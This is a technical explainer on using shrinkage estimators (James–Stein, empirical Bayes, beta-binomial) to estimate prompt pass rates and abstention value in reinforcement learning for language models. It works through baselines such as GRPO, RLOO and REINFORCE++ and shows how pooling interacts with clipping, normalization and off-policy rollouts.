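# Shrinkage estimation of prompt difficulty and abstention value in reinforcement learning for language models

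## What is estimated for each prompt, and how noisy a few samples are

Shrinkage estimation is a statistical technique for estimating many similar quantities at once. It pulls each noisy estimate partway toward a value that comes from other data, such as the average of all the estimates. This adds a little bias but reduces random error by more. The statisticians Charles Stein and Willard James developed the idea between 1956 and 1961. In reinforcement learning for language models, it can estimate how likely the model is to answer a given prompt correctly and how much the model would gain or lose by declining to answer. Sampling responses takes a lot of compute, so trainers usually have only a handful per prompt from which to estimate either quantity.

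### From rollouts to an update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a checker scores the model's responses. At each training step, the trainer draws a batch of prompts and the model writes several responses, called rollouts, to each. The number of rollouts per prompt is the group size, G. The checker gives each rollout a reward, usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the checker compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, and runs competition code against test cases. A policy-gradient update then adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded responses more probable and badly rewarded ones less so.

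These rewards depend on the prompt's pass rate, p, the probability that the current model answers the prompt correctly when it attempts an answer. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats each reward as an independent coin toss that lands on 1 with probability p. The pass rate cannot be observed directly, and it drifts because every update changes the model.

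For one rollout y to a prompt x, the policy-gradient update is proportional to

(r − b) × ∇ log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the response, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. The reward is r, the baseline is b, and the difference r − b is the advantage. The update makes a rollout more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative.

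Subtracting a baseline leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, as long as b is independent of the response in question. The reason is that probabilities must sum to one: averaged over all possible responses, the gradients of the log-probability cancel, and so does any constant multiple of them. What the baseline does change is the scatter around that average. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, split the expected squared gap between reward and baseline into two parts:

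E[(r − b)²] = Var(r) + (b − p)²

No baseline can remove the variance of the reward itself, but the other term is zero when b equals p. A good baseline is therefore, to a close approximation, a good estimate of the pass rate. The baseline with the lowest gradient variance also depends on the size of each response's gradient, but accounting for that size takes a lot of computation and practitioners usually ignore it.

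### Three common baselines

Earlier methods trained a second network, often about as large as the model, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network and introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the average reward of the prompt's own group as the baseline. For a group of G samples whose rewards sum to R, the baseline is R/G. GRPO subtracts this baseline from each reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Zeng and colleagues cite later work that omits this division because it biases the objective without improving results.

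A small flaw remains in the baseline R/G, which includes the rollout's own reward. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which *Back to Basics* (2024) brought to language models, averages only the other rollouts, so the baseline for a rollout with reward r is (R − r)/(G − 1). The resulting advantage is G/(G − 1) times the GRPO advantage before division by the standard deviation, or 8/7 times with eight rollouts. The update for a prompt therefore has the same direction under both methods and differs only in length.

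*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean reward over the whole batch as its baseline, rather than the group mean (the batch mean is the sum of R over all n prompts divided by nG), and also divides by the standard deviation of the batch. Hu and colleagues argue that statistics from four or eight rollouts are unstable, while those from a batch of 1,024 or more are nearly constant. They also offer a variant that subtracts the group mean first and then normalizes over the batch, so a training run described as using REINFORCE++ may use either baseline.

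Consider a group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, in a batch whose average reward is 0.6. Before any division by a standard deviation, the methods give:

| Method | Baseline | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| RLOO | 0.14 if correct, 0.29 if wrong | +0.86 | −0.29 |
| REINFORCE++ (batch mean) | 0.60 | +0.40 | −0.60 |

Scoring against the batch mean treats this prompt as average in difficulty. Correct answers get less credit than they would against the group mean, and wrong answers get a larger penalty.

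Group sizes are small because rollouts are long. Zeng and colleagues give 2, 4 or 8 rollouts per prompt as typical, and say that even industrial training rarely goes above 32. DeepSeek-R1 used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions per step, with responses of up to 32,768 tokens and later 65,536. More recently, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) uses 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each, and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses 16 per prompt. Some groups are larger. The original DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question, and *Tmax* (2026) trains command-line agents with groups of 32, after early experiments in which training was more prone to collapse with groups of 8. But practitioners will most often work with groups of 4 to 16.

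### When declining to answer pays

Under a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, "I don't know" earns the same as a mistake. Guessing can never do worse than abstaining, and does better whenever p is above zero. To make abstention a worthwhile action, the reward has to separate it from error. The usual scheme gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. The expected reward of attempting the prompt is then

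p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = (1 + c)p − c

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if this expression is positive, which means

p > c/(1 + c)

The right-hand side is the abstention threshold, which is 0.5 for c = 1 and 0.75 for c = 3. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, sets c = 4, which gives a confidence threshold of 0.8. With c = 0 the threshold is zero, and the scheme is the same as ordinary accuracy scoring.

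One can also choose the threshold first and solve the same rule for c. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target t in each evaluation prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. (The preprint lists the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If abstaining scores a instead of zero, the threshold becomes (a + c)/(1 + c). In training experiments, *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) varies the penalty, and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varies the reward for abstaining.

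The abstention value of a prompt is the expected reward of declining it minus the expected reward of attempting it. Under the basic scheme this is c − (1 + c)p, which is positive when the pass rate p is below the threshold and negative when it is above. Calibrated abstention means abstaining on prompts whose pass rate is below the threshold and answering the rest.

How often a model abstains is a poor guide to whether it follows a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stating the threshold in the prompt. At a threshold of 0.75, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a model following the rule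 should never abstain less as the threshold rises. Checking whether a model follows the threshold requires comparing its decision on each prompt with its pass rate on that prompt, so the pass rate must be estimated well enough to use.

### How much a small group reveals

The natural estimate is the share of rollouts that are correct. Over many repeated groups it averages out to p, but any one group can land far away. Its standard error, the typical size of the miss, is √(p(1 − p)/G). At p = 0.5:

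| Group size G | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.18 |
| 16 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.06 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many rollouts. At p = 0.5, a trainer would need 100 rollouts for a single prompt to reduce it to 0.05. The penalty c for wrong answers magnifies this error, because the formula for the abstention value multiplies p by 1 + c. With c = 3 and G = 8, a prompt at the threshold of 0.75 has a standard error of 0.15 in its pass rate and 0.61 in its abstention value, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1.

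With only eight rollouts, it is easy to mistake a hard prompt for an impossible one. If the model's success probability on a prompt is p = 0.1, all eight rollouts fail 43% of the time. Even at p = 0.31, they all fail about one time in twenty.

A group is saturated when every rollout in it receives the same reward. With correct-or-wrong rewards, the probability of this is p^G + (1 − p)^G. With eight rollouts, that is below 1% at p = 0.5 and 43% at both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9. Under GRPO or RLOO, every advantage in a saturated group is zero, so the prompt contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, tested Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 37,970 maths prompts before any reinforcement learning. The model's eight attempts were either all correct or all wrong on 51.4% of the prompts.

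Some training recipes discard saturated groups, which keeps uninformative data out of the update but biases pass-rate estimates made from the groups that remain. Yang and colleagues prove that the group mean, which is unbiased over all groups, is too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones when only mixed groups are kept. For example, when p = 0.1 and G = 8, a mixed group has at least one correct rollout, so its mean is at least 0.125, and the average over mixed groups is about 0.18.

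Estimation errors matter most for abstention when they put a prompt on the wrong side of the threshold. With c = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so the model should answer a prompt with p = 0.6, for an expected reward of 0.2. But about 17% of eight-rollout groups have a success rate below 0.5, and another 23% have exactly four correct answers, which favors neither choice. If the penalty rises to c = 3, the threshold becomes 0.75, and answering the same prompt has an expected reward of −0.6. Yet about 11% of groups have seven or eight correct answers, which wrongly suggests that the model should answer.

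Noise can also make equally difficult prompts look easy or hard. If all 128 prompts in a batch had a true pass rate of 0.5 and each got eight rollouts, an average of 18.5 prompts would show two or fewer correct answers, and another 18.5 would show six or more.

Pooling can remove this kind of false difference. The other 127 prompts supply more than a thousand further rollouts, and if prompts tend to be alike, the batch mean is a better guide to any one prompt's pass rate than its own eight results. Real batches are mixed, however. Zeng and colleagues describe the two extremes: the prompt's own mean is right on average but noisy, while the batch mean is steady but substantially biased when prompts differ. An estimate between the two has some of the noise and some of the bias. Suppose a prompt has a true pass rate of 0.25 and shows two correct rollouts out of eight, in a batch that averages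 0.8. Moving its estimate halfway to the batch mean gives 0.525. At c = 1 that is just high enough to recommend answering, although each answer loses 0.5 on average. Practitioners need to borrow enough from other prompts to reduce the noise without hiding the prompts that the model cannot answer.

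## Three ways to borrow strength from other prompts

An estimate that lies between a prompt's own success rate and the batch mean has the form

estimate = (1 − λ) × own rate + λ × pooled value

The shrinkage coefficient λ runs from 0, which keeps the prompt's own result, to 1, which replaces it with the pooled value. The statistician John Tukey called using other cases in this way "borrowing strength". The James–Stein formula, empirical Bayes and the beta-binomial model all set λ by comparing the noise in each estimate with the spread of the true values. Their assumptions differ, however, and success counts from four or eight rollouts violate some of them.

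### Stein's theorem

Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, considered n unknown quantities θ₁, …, θₙ with one noisy measurement zᵢ of each. The errors are independent and normal, with the same known variance v. The obvious estimate of each θᵢ is zᵢ, and the total error is the squared error summed over all n quantities. With one or two quantities, any rule that improves on the expected total error of the obvious estimates for some true values does worse for others. Stein proved that with three or more, some rule has a lower expected total error than the obvious estimates whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated.

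James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, supplied an explicit rule. Fix a target T before seeing the data, and let Q be the sum of the squared distances (zᵢ − T)². The estimate of θᵢ is then

T + (1 − λ)(zᵢ − T), with λ = (n − 2)v/Q

When the measurements cluster near the target, Q is small and the shrinkage is strong. If every true value equals T, the expected total squared error is 2v for any n, compared with nv for the raw measurements. The expected error after shrinkage rises toward nv as the true values move away from the target, but always stays below it.

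If Q is very small, λ exceeds 1 and the formula moves every estimate past the target. Capping λ at 1 prevents this and gives the "positive-part" estimator. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, cite proofs that the cap lowers the expected error for all true values.

Trainers seldom have a target fixed in advance, so the natural choice is the mean of the measurements, z̄. Estimating the target from the same data costs one more degree of freedom. The coefficient becomes

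λ = min(1, (n − 3)v / Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)

and the theorem now needs at least four quantities.

To see why shrinkage helps, hold both λ and T fixed. The expected total squared error is

(1 − λ)² nv + λ² Σ(θᵢ − T)²

The left-hand term is noise and the right-hand term is bias. Raising λ slightly above zero cuts the noise in proportion to λ but adds bias only in proportion to λ². A little shrinkage therefore always helps, even with a single quantity, but the right amount depends on the unknown distances θᵢ − T. With several measurements, Q indicates how large those distances are, because on average it equals Σ(θᵢ − T)² + nv.

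A short proof in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, the opening chapter of Bradley Efron's textbook *Large-Scale Inference*, shows that three measurements are enough. The expected total error of the James–Stein rule with a fixed target is

nv − (n − 2)² v² E[1/Q]

The subtracted term is zero for n = 2 and positive for every larger n. The proof uses the normal distribution in one step, where integration by parts turns the covariance between each estimate and its measurement into an average slope.

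The theorem guarantees a lower total error, but the error for an individual quantity can increase. Stein worked out roughly how much, for large n. If one true value is √n standard errors from the target and all the others are exactly on it, shrinkage halves the total expected squared error, from nv to about nv/2, but half of the remaining error falls on the one outlier. The outlier's expected squared error is then about n/4 times what its own measurement would give, or about 32 times for n = 128.

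Efron's chapter has a milder example, a simulation with ten true values, error variance 1 and a shrinkage target of zero. Nine of the true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Over 1,000 repetitions, shrinkage lowered the average total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13. The error fell for each of the first nine values but rose from 1.08 to 2.04 for the tenth.

### Eighteen baseball players

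Efron and Morris tested the method on the 1970 batting averages of 18 major-league players. A batting average is the share of a player's official turns at bat that produce a hit. They used each player's first 45 at bats to predict his average over the rest of the season, typically several hundred more at bats, and treated that later average as the true value. They wanted 30 to 50 at bats so that the normal approximation would be adequate, and they included Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, as a difficult case.

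After a transformation to make the variances nearly equal, the formula gave λ = 0.79, so each estimate moved about four-fifths of the way to the group mean. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, in units of the sampling variance. The shrunken estimate was closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. Five of them show the range of outcomes:

| Player | First 45 at bats | James–Stein estimate | Rest of season |
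|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Clemente's raw average was .054 above his later average, and his shrunken one was .056 below it. Efron and Morris also tested a version that limits how far shrinkage can move any one estimate, and its estimate for Clemente was much closer to his later average.

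Such heavy pooling worked because the players were alike. Their later averages ranged from .200 to .346, which is narrow compared with the noise in 45 at bats. Pass rates in a training batch can vary much more widely, from 0 to 1.

### Empirical Bayes: estimating the spread of the true values

Bayesian statistics reaches the same formula from another direction. Suppose that the true values themselves come from a normal distribution with mean M and variance s, called the prior. Each measurement adds normal noise with variance v. The best estimate of θᵢ under squared error weights the measurement and the prior mean by the inverse of their variances:

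(zᵢ/v + M/s) / (1/v + 1/s) = (1 − λ)zᵢ + λM, with λ = v/(v + s)

If the between-prompt variance s equals the sampling variance v, then λ is one half and the expected squared error is half that of the raw measurement. When s is much larger than v, the estimate stays close to the prompt's own result.

A fully Bayesian analyst has to supply M and s, but in empirical Bayes the analyst estimates them from the batch. Under the model, the measurements scatter around M with variance v + s, so their mean estimates M and their spread estimates v + s. In particular, (n − 3)/Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² is an unbiased estimate of 1/(v + s). Multiplying it by v gives the James–Stein coefficient, which therefore estimates v/(v + s).

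Estimating M and s adds error, and Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*, give a formula for the resulting total. Without the cap, the expected total error, averaged over the prior, is v[n − (n − 3)λ], where λ is the true ratio. If λ = 0.5 and there are 128 prompts, the total is 65.5v, compared with 64v if M and s were known and 128v for the raw measurements. With six prompts, the corresponding figures are 4.5v, 3v and 6v, so having to estimate M and s loses half of the possible reduction in error.

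The ratio v/(v + s) does not depend on the normal distribution. Datta and Ghosh use only means and variances to show that it minimizes expected squared error among linear unbiased predictors. Zeng and colleagues derive the same ratio for prompts, but note that the James–Stein guarantee does not carry over directly because rewards are not normal.

A normal prior also makes extreme outliers very improbable, so it can pull their estimates too far toward the batch mean. Suppose 127 prompts have a pass rate of 0.8 and one has a pass rate of 0.1, with eight rollouts each. The sampling variance averages 0.020 and the between-prompt variance is only 0.004, so λ is 0.84. That value is close to the best for the batch as a whole, but it makes the estimate for the hard prompt average about 0.68, far above its true pass rate.

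When measurements have unequal but known variances, each gets its own shrinkage coefficient, vᵢ/(vᵢ + s). Efron and Morris applied this to toxoplasmosis prevalence in 36 cities in El Salvador, measured relative to the rate expected from each city's age distribution. One city had an excess of 0.293 with a standard error of 0.304, and another had 0.214 with a standard error of 0.039. Shrinkage toward zero changed these to 0.035 and 0.192, reversing their order. Prompts with different numbers of rollouts can swap order in the same way. The Fay–Herriot model extends the approach to targets that come from a regression.

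### Why success counts need more care

Success rates violate the assumption of a known, equal variance because their sampling variance, p(1 − p)/G, depends on the pass rate p. With eight rollouts (G = 8), the variance is 0.031 at p = 0.5 and 0.006 at p = 0.95.

Estimating the variance separately for each prompt makes matters worse, because the prompts with the most extreme results need the most correction and would get none. The usual estimate from a group with success rate r is r(1 − r)/(G − 1), which is zero for a group with no successes out of four. Then λ = vᵢ/(vᵢ + s) is also zero, which leaves the estimated pass rate at exactly zero, even though a prompt with p = 0.3 fails all four times in 24% of groups. A group with two successes out of four gets the most shrinkage, because its estimated variance of 0.083 is the largest possible for that group size.

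One remedy is to average the variance estimates over all groups and use a single v, as Zeng and colleagues do. Efron and Morris instead transformed each batting average y to √G × arcsin(2y − 1), which has a variance of about 1 at most success rates. With 45 at bats, the standard deviation stayed within 0.036 of 1 for success rates from 0.15 to 0.85. Eight rollouts are too few for the transform to work well, since the standard deviation is about 1.10 at p = 0.5, 1.26 at p = 0.9 and 0.56 at p = 0.99.

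The full theorem does not hold for counts. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (Nguyen, Pal and Dang, 2026) cites a 1971 result by Johnson that no shrinkage estimator beats the raw proportions of several binomials for every set of true values. This is because the raw proportions have no error to reduce when every pass rate is exactly 0 or 1.

Shrinkage can still lower the average error in the batches that actually occur. Efron's chapter applies the James–Stein formula to the untransformed batting averages, with one common variance, and the squared error falls to 28% of its original value. Chen and Lei (2025), in *Compound Estimation for Binomials*, warn that the normal approximation becomes inaccurate when counts or success rates are small. They instead derive an estimate of the average squared error from the binomial distribution and choose the weight on the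 overall mean that minimizes this estimate. Their method requires at least two trials per unit and, under mild conditions, has a lower average error than the raw proportions when the number of units is large.

### The beta-binomial model

The beta-binomial model treats the successes as counts of coin tosses from the start. It assumes that pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Two numbers describe the curve: the prior mean m and the prior strength κ. After k successes in G rollouts, the estimate of the pass rate is the posterior mean

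(k + κm)/(G + κ)

This is the success rate after adding κ imaginary rollouts, of which a fraction m succeed. The shrinkage coefficient is κ/(G + κ), which falls automatically as a prompt gets more rollouts. With m = 0.6 and κ = 4, a prompt that has never succeeded gets these estimates:

| Result | λ | Estimated pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0 of 8 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 0 of 16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

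The groups with no successes cause no trouble here, because the formula never uses a separate variance for each group.

The coefficient agrees with the one from the normal model. Under a beta prior, the between-prompt variance is s = m(1 − m)/(κ + 1), and the average sampling variance is v = κm(1 − m)/[G(κ + 1)]. Substituting both into v/(v + s) gives κ/(G + κ). For example, if pass rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, m would be 0.5 and κ would be 2, so eight rollouts would give λ = 0.2.

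The beta-binomial model adds a full probability distribution for each prompt's pass rate. With a uniform prior, six successes in eight attempts give an estimate of 0.70 and a 40% probability that the true pass rate is above 0.75.

The R function *ebb_fit_prior* offers two common ways to fit m and κ. The method of moments sets m to the average success rate and finds the κ that matches the observed variance. With equal group sizes, this gives κ = Gv/s. Maximum likelihood searches for the m and κ that make the observed counts most probable.

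Either way, fitting the prior takes many prompts. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the likelihood from a single group has no maximum at finite values of the prior's parameters. If the group has both successes and failures, the likelihood keeps rising as the prior narrows around the group's own success rate, and the shrunken estimate ends up equal to the raw one. Even a very large batch doesn't fully determine the prior. Groups of four determine only the first four moments of the distribution of pass rates, and many distributions share those moments, so the rest of the prior's shape comes from assuming a beta distribution.

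*DIAG* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies this estimator to topics when training a language model. A teacher model writes new maths problems for a student model, and a problem counts as useful if the student's rollouts include both a right and a wrong answer. For each topic, the method uses the posterior-mean formula to shrink the share of useful problems toward the global share, and samples topics in proportion to the result. This keeps a topic with only a few attempts from gaining or losing most of its share of the samples by luck.

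### Two batches of six prompts

Two example batches each have six prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt. In the mixed batch, the prompts have 0, 2, 5, 6, 7 and 8 successes. In the uniform batch, they have 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. For each batch, the sampling variance v is the average of r(1 − r)/7 over the six prompts, where r is a prompt's success rate. The James–Stein coefficient is 3v divided by the sum of the squared distances of these rates from the batch mean.

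| | Mixed batch | Uniform batch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 0.583 | 0.563 |
| Sampling variance v | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| Observed variance of the six rates | 0.148 | 0.017 |
| Sum of squared distances | 0.740 | 0.086 |
| Coefficient before the cap | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| λ after the cap | 0.07 | 1 |

The two batches have almost the same mean but very different spreads. In the mixed batch, the success rates vary almost nine times as much as noise alone would produce, so most of the differences are real. Shrinkage moves the estimate for the prompt with no successes from 0 to 0.04, and the estimate for the prompt with eight from 1 to 0.97.

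In the uniform batch, the rates vary only half as much as noise alone would produce on average. There is no evidence of a real difference between the prompts, so all six estimates become 0.56. Without the cap, the prompt with three successes would get 0.59 and the prompt with six would get 0.53, reversing their order.

A moment fit of the beta-binomial model gives similar results. For the mixed batch, s is 0.148 − 0.017 = 0.131, so κ is about 1 and λ is 0.12. James–Stein gives 0.07 because it uses n − 3 where this calculation uses n − 1. The difference matters with six prompts, but with 128 it changes λ by less than 2%. For the uniform batch, subtracting v from the observed variance gives a negative number, so the fit sets s to zero. This makes κ infinite, which again means full pooling.

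The uniform batch can be fully pooled even if its six true pass rates differ. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 0.1 around the same mean, the coefficient would still exceed 1 in nearly one batch in five under the normal approximation. Datta and Ghosh cite a proof that this probability falls exponentially as the number of units grows, so larger batches mostly avoid the problem. In a small batch, full pooling can change a decision. With an abstention threshold of 0.5, the prompt with three successes out of eight would be declined based on its own pass rate but answered based on the pooled estimate of 0.56.

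## First decide where the estimate will be used

Whether pooling does any harm depends on where the estimate enters training. A trainer can use a per-prompt estimate in five places:

- as the baseline
- as the divisor that scales the advantages
- as a term in the reward or the advantage, such as a bonus for abstaining on hard prompts
- in a rule for choosing which prompts to train on
- as the source of a training label, such as "I don't know" for a prompt that the model usually fails

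An error in a baseline mostly changes the noise in training. In the other four places, it changes what the model learns.

### Why a baseline can be wrong

Take a prompt x and one rollout y, and let b be any number that is independent of y once the prompt is known. The baseline's average contribution to the update is

E[b ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[b] × Σ π(y | x) ∇ log π(y | x)

= E[b] × Σ ∇π(y | x)

= E[b] × ∇ Σ π(y | x) = E[b] × ∇1 = 0

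The sums run over all possible responses. The first line uses independence, the second uses the identity ∇ log π = ∇π/π, and the third uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) gives this argument for a constant baseline and credits the result to Ronald Williams, who published it in 1992.

The proof doesn't require b to be accurate. It can come from other rollouts for the same prompt, other prompts, earlier training steps or a prediction based on the prompt's text, but it can't depend on the response it is used to score. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) predict the baseline from the model's internal states, including those from the response itself. To keep each baseline independent of the response it is used to score, they sample two rollouts per prompt and use each one's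 internal states to predict the baseline for the other.

In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write many published advantages as c(p)(r − b), where p is the prompt's pass rate, r is the reward and b is the baseline. For correct-or-wrong rewards, the expected update is then c(p)∇p, whatever b is. If c is constant, training raises the average pass rate. If c = 1/p, it raises the average logarithm of the pass rate, which gives hard prompts more weight. A pooled baseline therefore leaves the expected update unchanged, while a pooled divisor alters it by changing c.

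### When the baseline includes the rollout's own reward

The group mean R/G breaks the independence condition. Suppose a trainer shrinks it to (1 − λ)R/G + λM, where M comes from other prompts. The advantage of a rollout with reward r is then

r − b = [1 − (1 − λ)/G] r − (terms that do not involve this rollout)

The proof above shows that the remaining terms average to zero, so the expected update is the usual one multiplied by 1 − (1 − λ)/G. With eight rollouts, this factor is 0.875 at λ = 0, 0.925 at λ = 0.4 and 1 at λ = 1. When all prompts share one λ and one group size, the expected update changes only by a slightly smaller step. If M is the mean of the whole batch, the rollout's reward also enters through M with weight λ/(nG), which is below 0.001 for 128 prompts with eight rollouts each.

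A λ that depends on the prompt's own results can scale the expected update differently for different prompts. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give an exact formula for this update when the weights depend only on a group's correct-or-wrong rewards. Let k be the number of correct answers among the other G − 1 rollouts. The expected update is w(p)∇p, where w(p) is the gap between the advantages a correct answer and a wrong answer would get, averaged over k. With a common λ, the gap is 1 − (1 − λ)/G for every k, so w is the same for all prompts.

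Suppose a trainer estimates the sampling variance separately for each prompt, with four rollouts, a between-prompt variance of 0.083 and a batch mean of 0.8. The coefficient λ is 0 for groups with zero or four correct answers, 0.43 for groups with one or three, and 0.5 for groups with two. The formula then gives w = 0.60 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.1 and w = 0.80 for one with a pass rate of 0.9. The trainer is therefore unintentionally optimizing an objective that gives the easy prompts a third more weight than the hard ones.

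With a third reward for abstaining, a data-dependent λ can also change the relative credit for correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions within one prompt. Computing λ from the other prompts avoids both problems. Zeng and colleagues do this and also leave the rollout's own reward out of the baseline. *EBPO* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes that reward and uses running statistics for the pooled part.

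### An abstention advantage with the wrong sign

Suppose a correct answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. The model abstains on a prompt a quarter of the time and has a pass rate of 0.2 when it attempts an answer. Attempts earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the prompt's mean reward is 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.45. The mean reward for the batch is +0.3.

The model should abstain on this prompt, since the abstention value is 0.6. But shrinkage raises the baseline toward the batch mean. At λ = 0.7, the baseline is 0.3 × (−0.45) + 0.7 × 0.3 = +0.075. An abstention has an advantage of −0.075, so the update appears to penalize abstaining.

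To find the full effect, let a single number z, the abstention logit, set the probability of abstaining: a = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Raising z by a small amount changes the log-probability of an abstention at the rate 1 − a = 0.75, and that of an attempt at the rate −a = −0.25. Multiplying each rate by the probability and the average advantage of that action gives its expected push on z:

| λ | Baseline | Advantage of abstaining | Average advantage of attempting | Push from abstentions | Push from attempts | Total push |
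|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.45 | +0.45 | −0.15 | +0.0844 | +0.0281 | +0.1125 |
| 0.4 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.45 | +0.0281 | +0.0844 | +0.1125 |
| 0.7 | +0.075 | −0.075 | −0.675 | −0.0141 | +0.1266 | +0.1125 |

The total never changes, because raising the baseline lowers the advantage of attempting by exactly as much as it lowers the advantage of abstaining. Making attempts less likely makes abstaining more likely. Algebraically, the total is a(1 − a) times the difference between the two average advantages, and the baseline cancels out of that difference:

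0.25 × 0.75 × [0 − (−0.6)] = 0.1125

These figures treat the baseline as independent of the rollout. Including the rollout's own reward in the baseline would multiply all three totals by 1 − (1 − λ)/G. The sign of one action's advantage does not show which way training moves the model, so a trainer who sees negative advantages on abstentions should compare them with the advantages of attempts at the same prompt before concluding that shrinkage has gone wrong.

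### What can break the cancellation

The cancellation holds for an average over fresh rollouts, with every rollout contributing in full. Practical training departs from this in several ways.

Trainers often make several updates from one batch. To limit how far the model moves, GRPO borrows a rule called clipping from proximal policy optimization (PPO). The rule uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability at sampling. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with a negative advantage stops once the ratio falls below 1 − ε. The sign of the advantage determines which limit applies, so moving the baseline can change which tokens drop out.

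At λ = 0.7, wrong answers supply all of the upward push on abstention in the example. If they had all reached the lower clipping limit and dropped out while the other responses still counted in full, the remaining push would be −0.049, toward answering. At λ = 0, it would be +0.030, toward abstaining. This case is extreme and is calculated at the starting probabilities, but it shows that shrinkage can make learning to abstain depend on responses that clipping removes.

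*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the upper limit also leaves rare responses little room to become more likely. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it stops contributing to the update, while one at 50% can rise to 60%. If the model seldom writes "I don't know", each batch therefore raises the probability of that response only slightly, even when its advantage is positive. The paper also describes conflicting findings on how much clipping bias affects learning.

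The proof requires the average to use the current model's probabilities, so it doesn't cover rollouts from an older version of the model unless the trainer corrects for the difference. Suppose the older version abstained half the time, the prompt's mean reward in its rollouts is −0.3, and the trainer makes no correction. The expected push on the current model's abstention logit is then 0.15 at λ = 0 but only 0.045 at λ = 0.7.

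Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove more generally that when an update uses another policy's rollouts, training can settle at the optimal policy only if the update meets at least one of two conditions. It can weight each whole response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, which becomes extremely noisy for long responses. Or it can penalize moving away from a reference model and use a baseline equal to the prompt's own optimal value, including that penalty. A mean over the prompt's own rollouts meets this baseline requirement at the optimum, but a baseline pulled toward other prompts generally does not. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) finds that when trainers clip the probability ratios, a positive baseline makes the policy more deterministic, and a negative one discourages it from raising probabilities far above their old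 values.

**Normalization.** Dividing every advantage in a batch by the same number changes only the size of the step. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation can produce enormous advantages when the baseline is pooled. If all eight rollouts abstain, the standard deviation is zero, so the divisor is just the tiny constant GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero. This is safe when the baseline is the group mean, because the numerator is also zero. With a pooled baseline, λ = 0.7 and a batch mean of 0.3, the numerator is −0.21, so a constant of 0.000001 would produce an advantage of −210,000. Han and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch's advantages.

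With few samples, a single group can push the model in the wrong direction even when the average update is right. Suppose the model has learned to abstain 90% of the time on the example prompt. With eight rollouts, every response is an abstention in 43% of groups. The group mean produces no update from these groups, but at λ = 0.7 each abstention has an advantage of −0.21, which pushes the model away from abstaining. Occasional failed attempts, with advantages near −1.2, make up for this on average. A cap on the size of each update would weaken these rare, large corrections more than the frequent, small pushes.

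Discarding saturated groups causes a further problem under a pooled baseline, because these groups then have nonzero advantages and the decision to discard a group depends on its rewards. With binary rewards, eight rollouts, λ = 0.5 and a batch mean of 0.6, discarding them gives a prompt with p = 0.1 about 15% less weight than one with p = 0.5. Under the group mean, discarding them leaves the sum of the updates unchanged, but a trainer who uses a pooled baseline should keep them.

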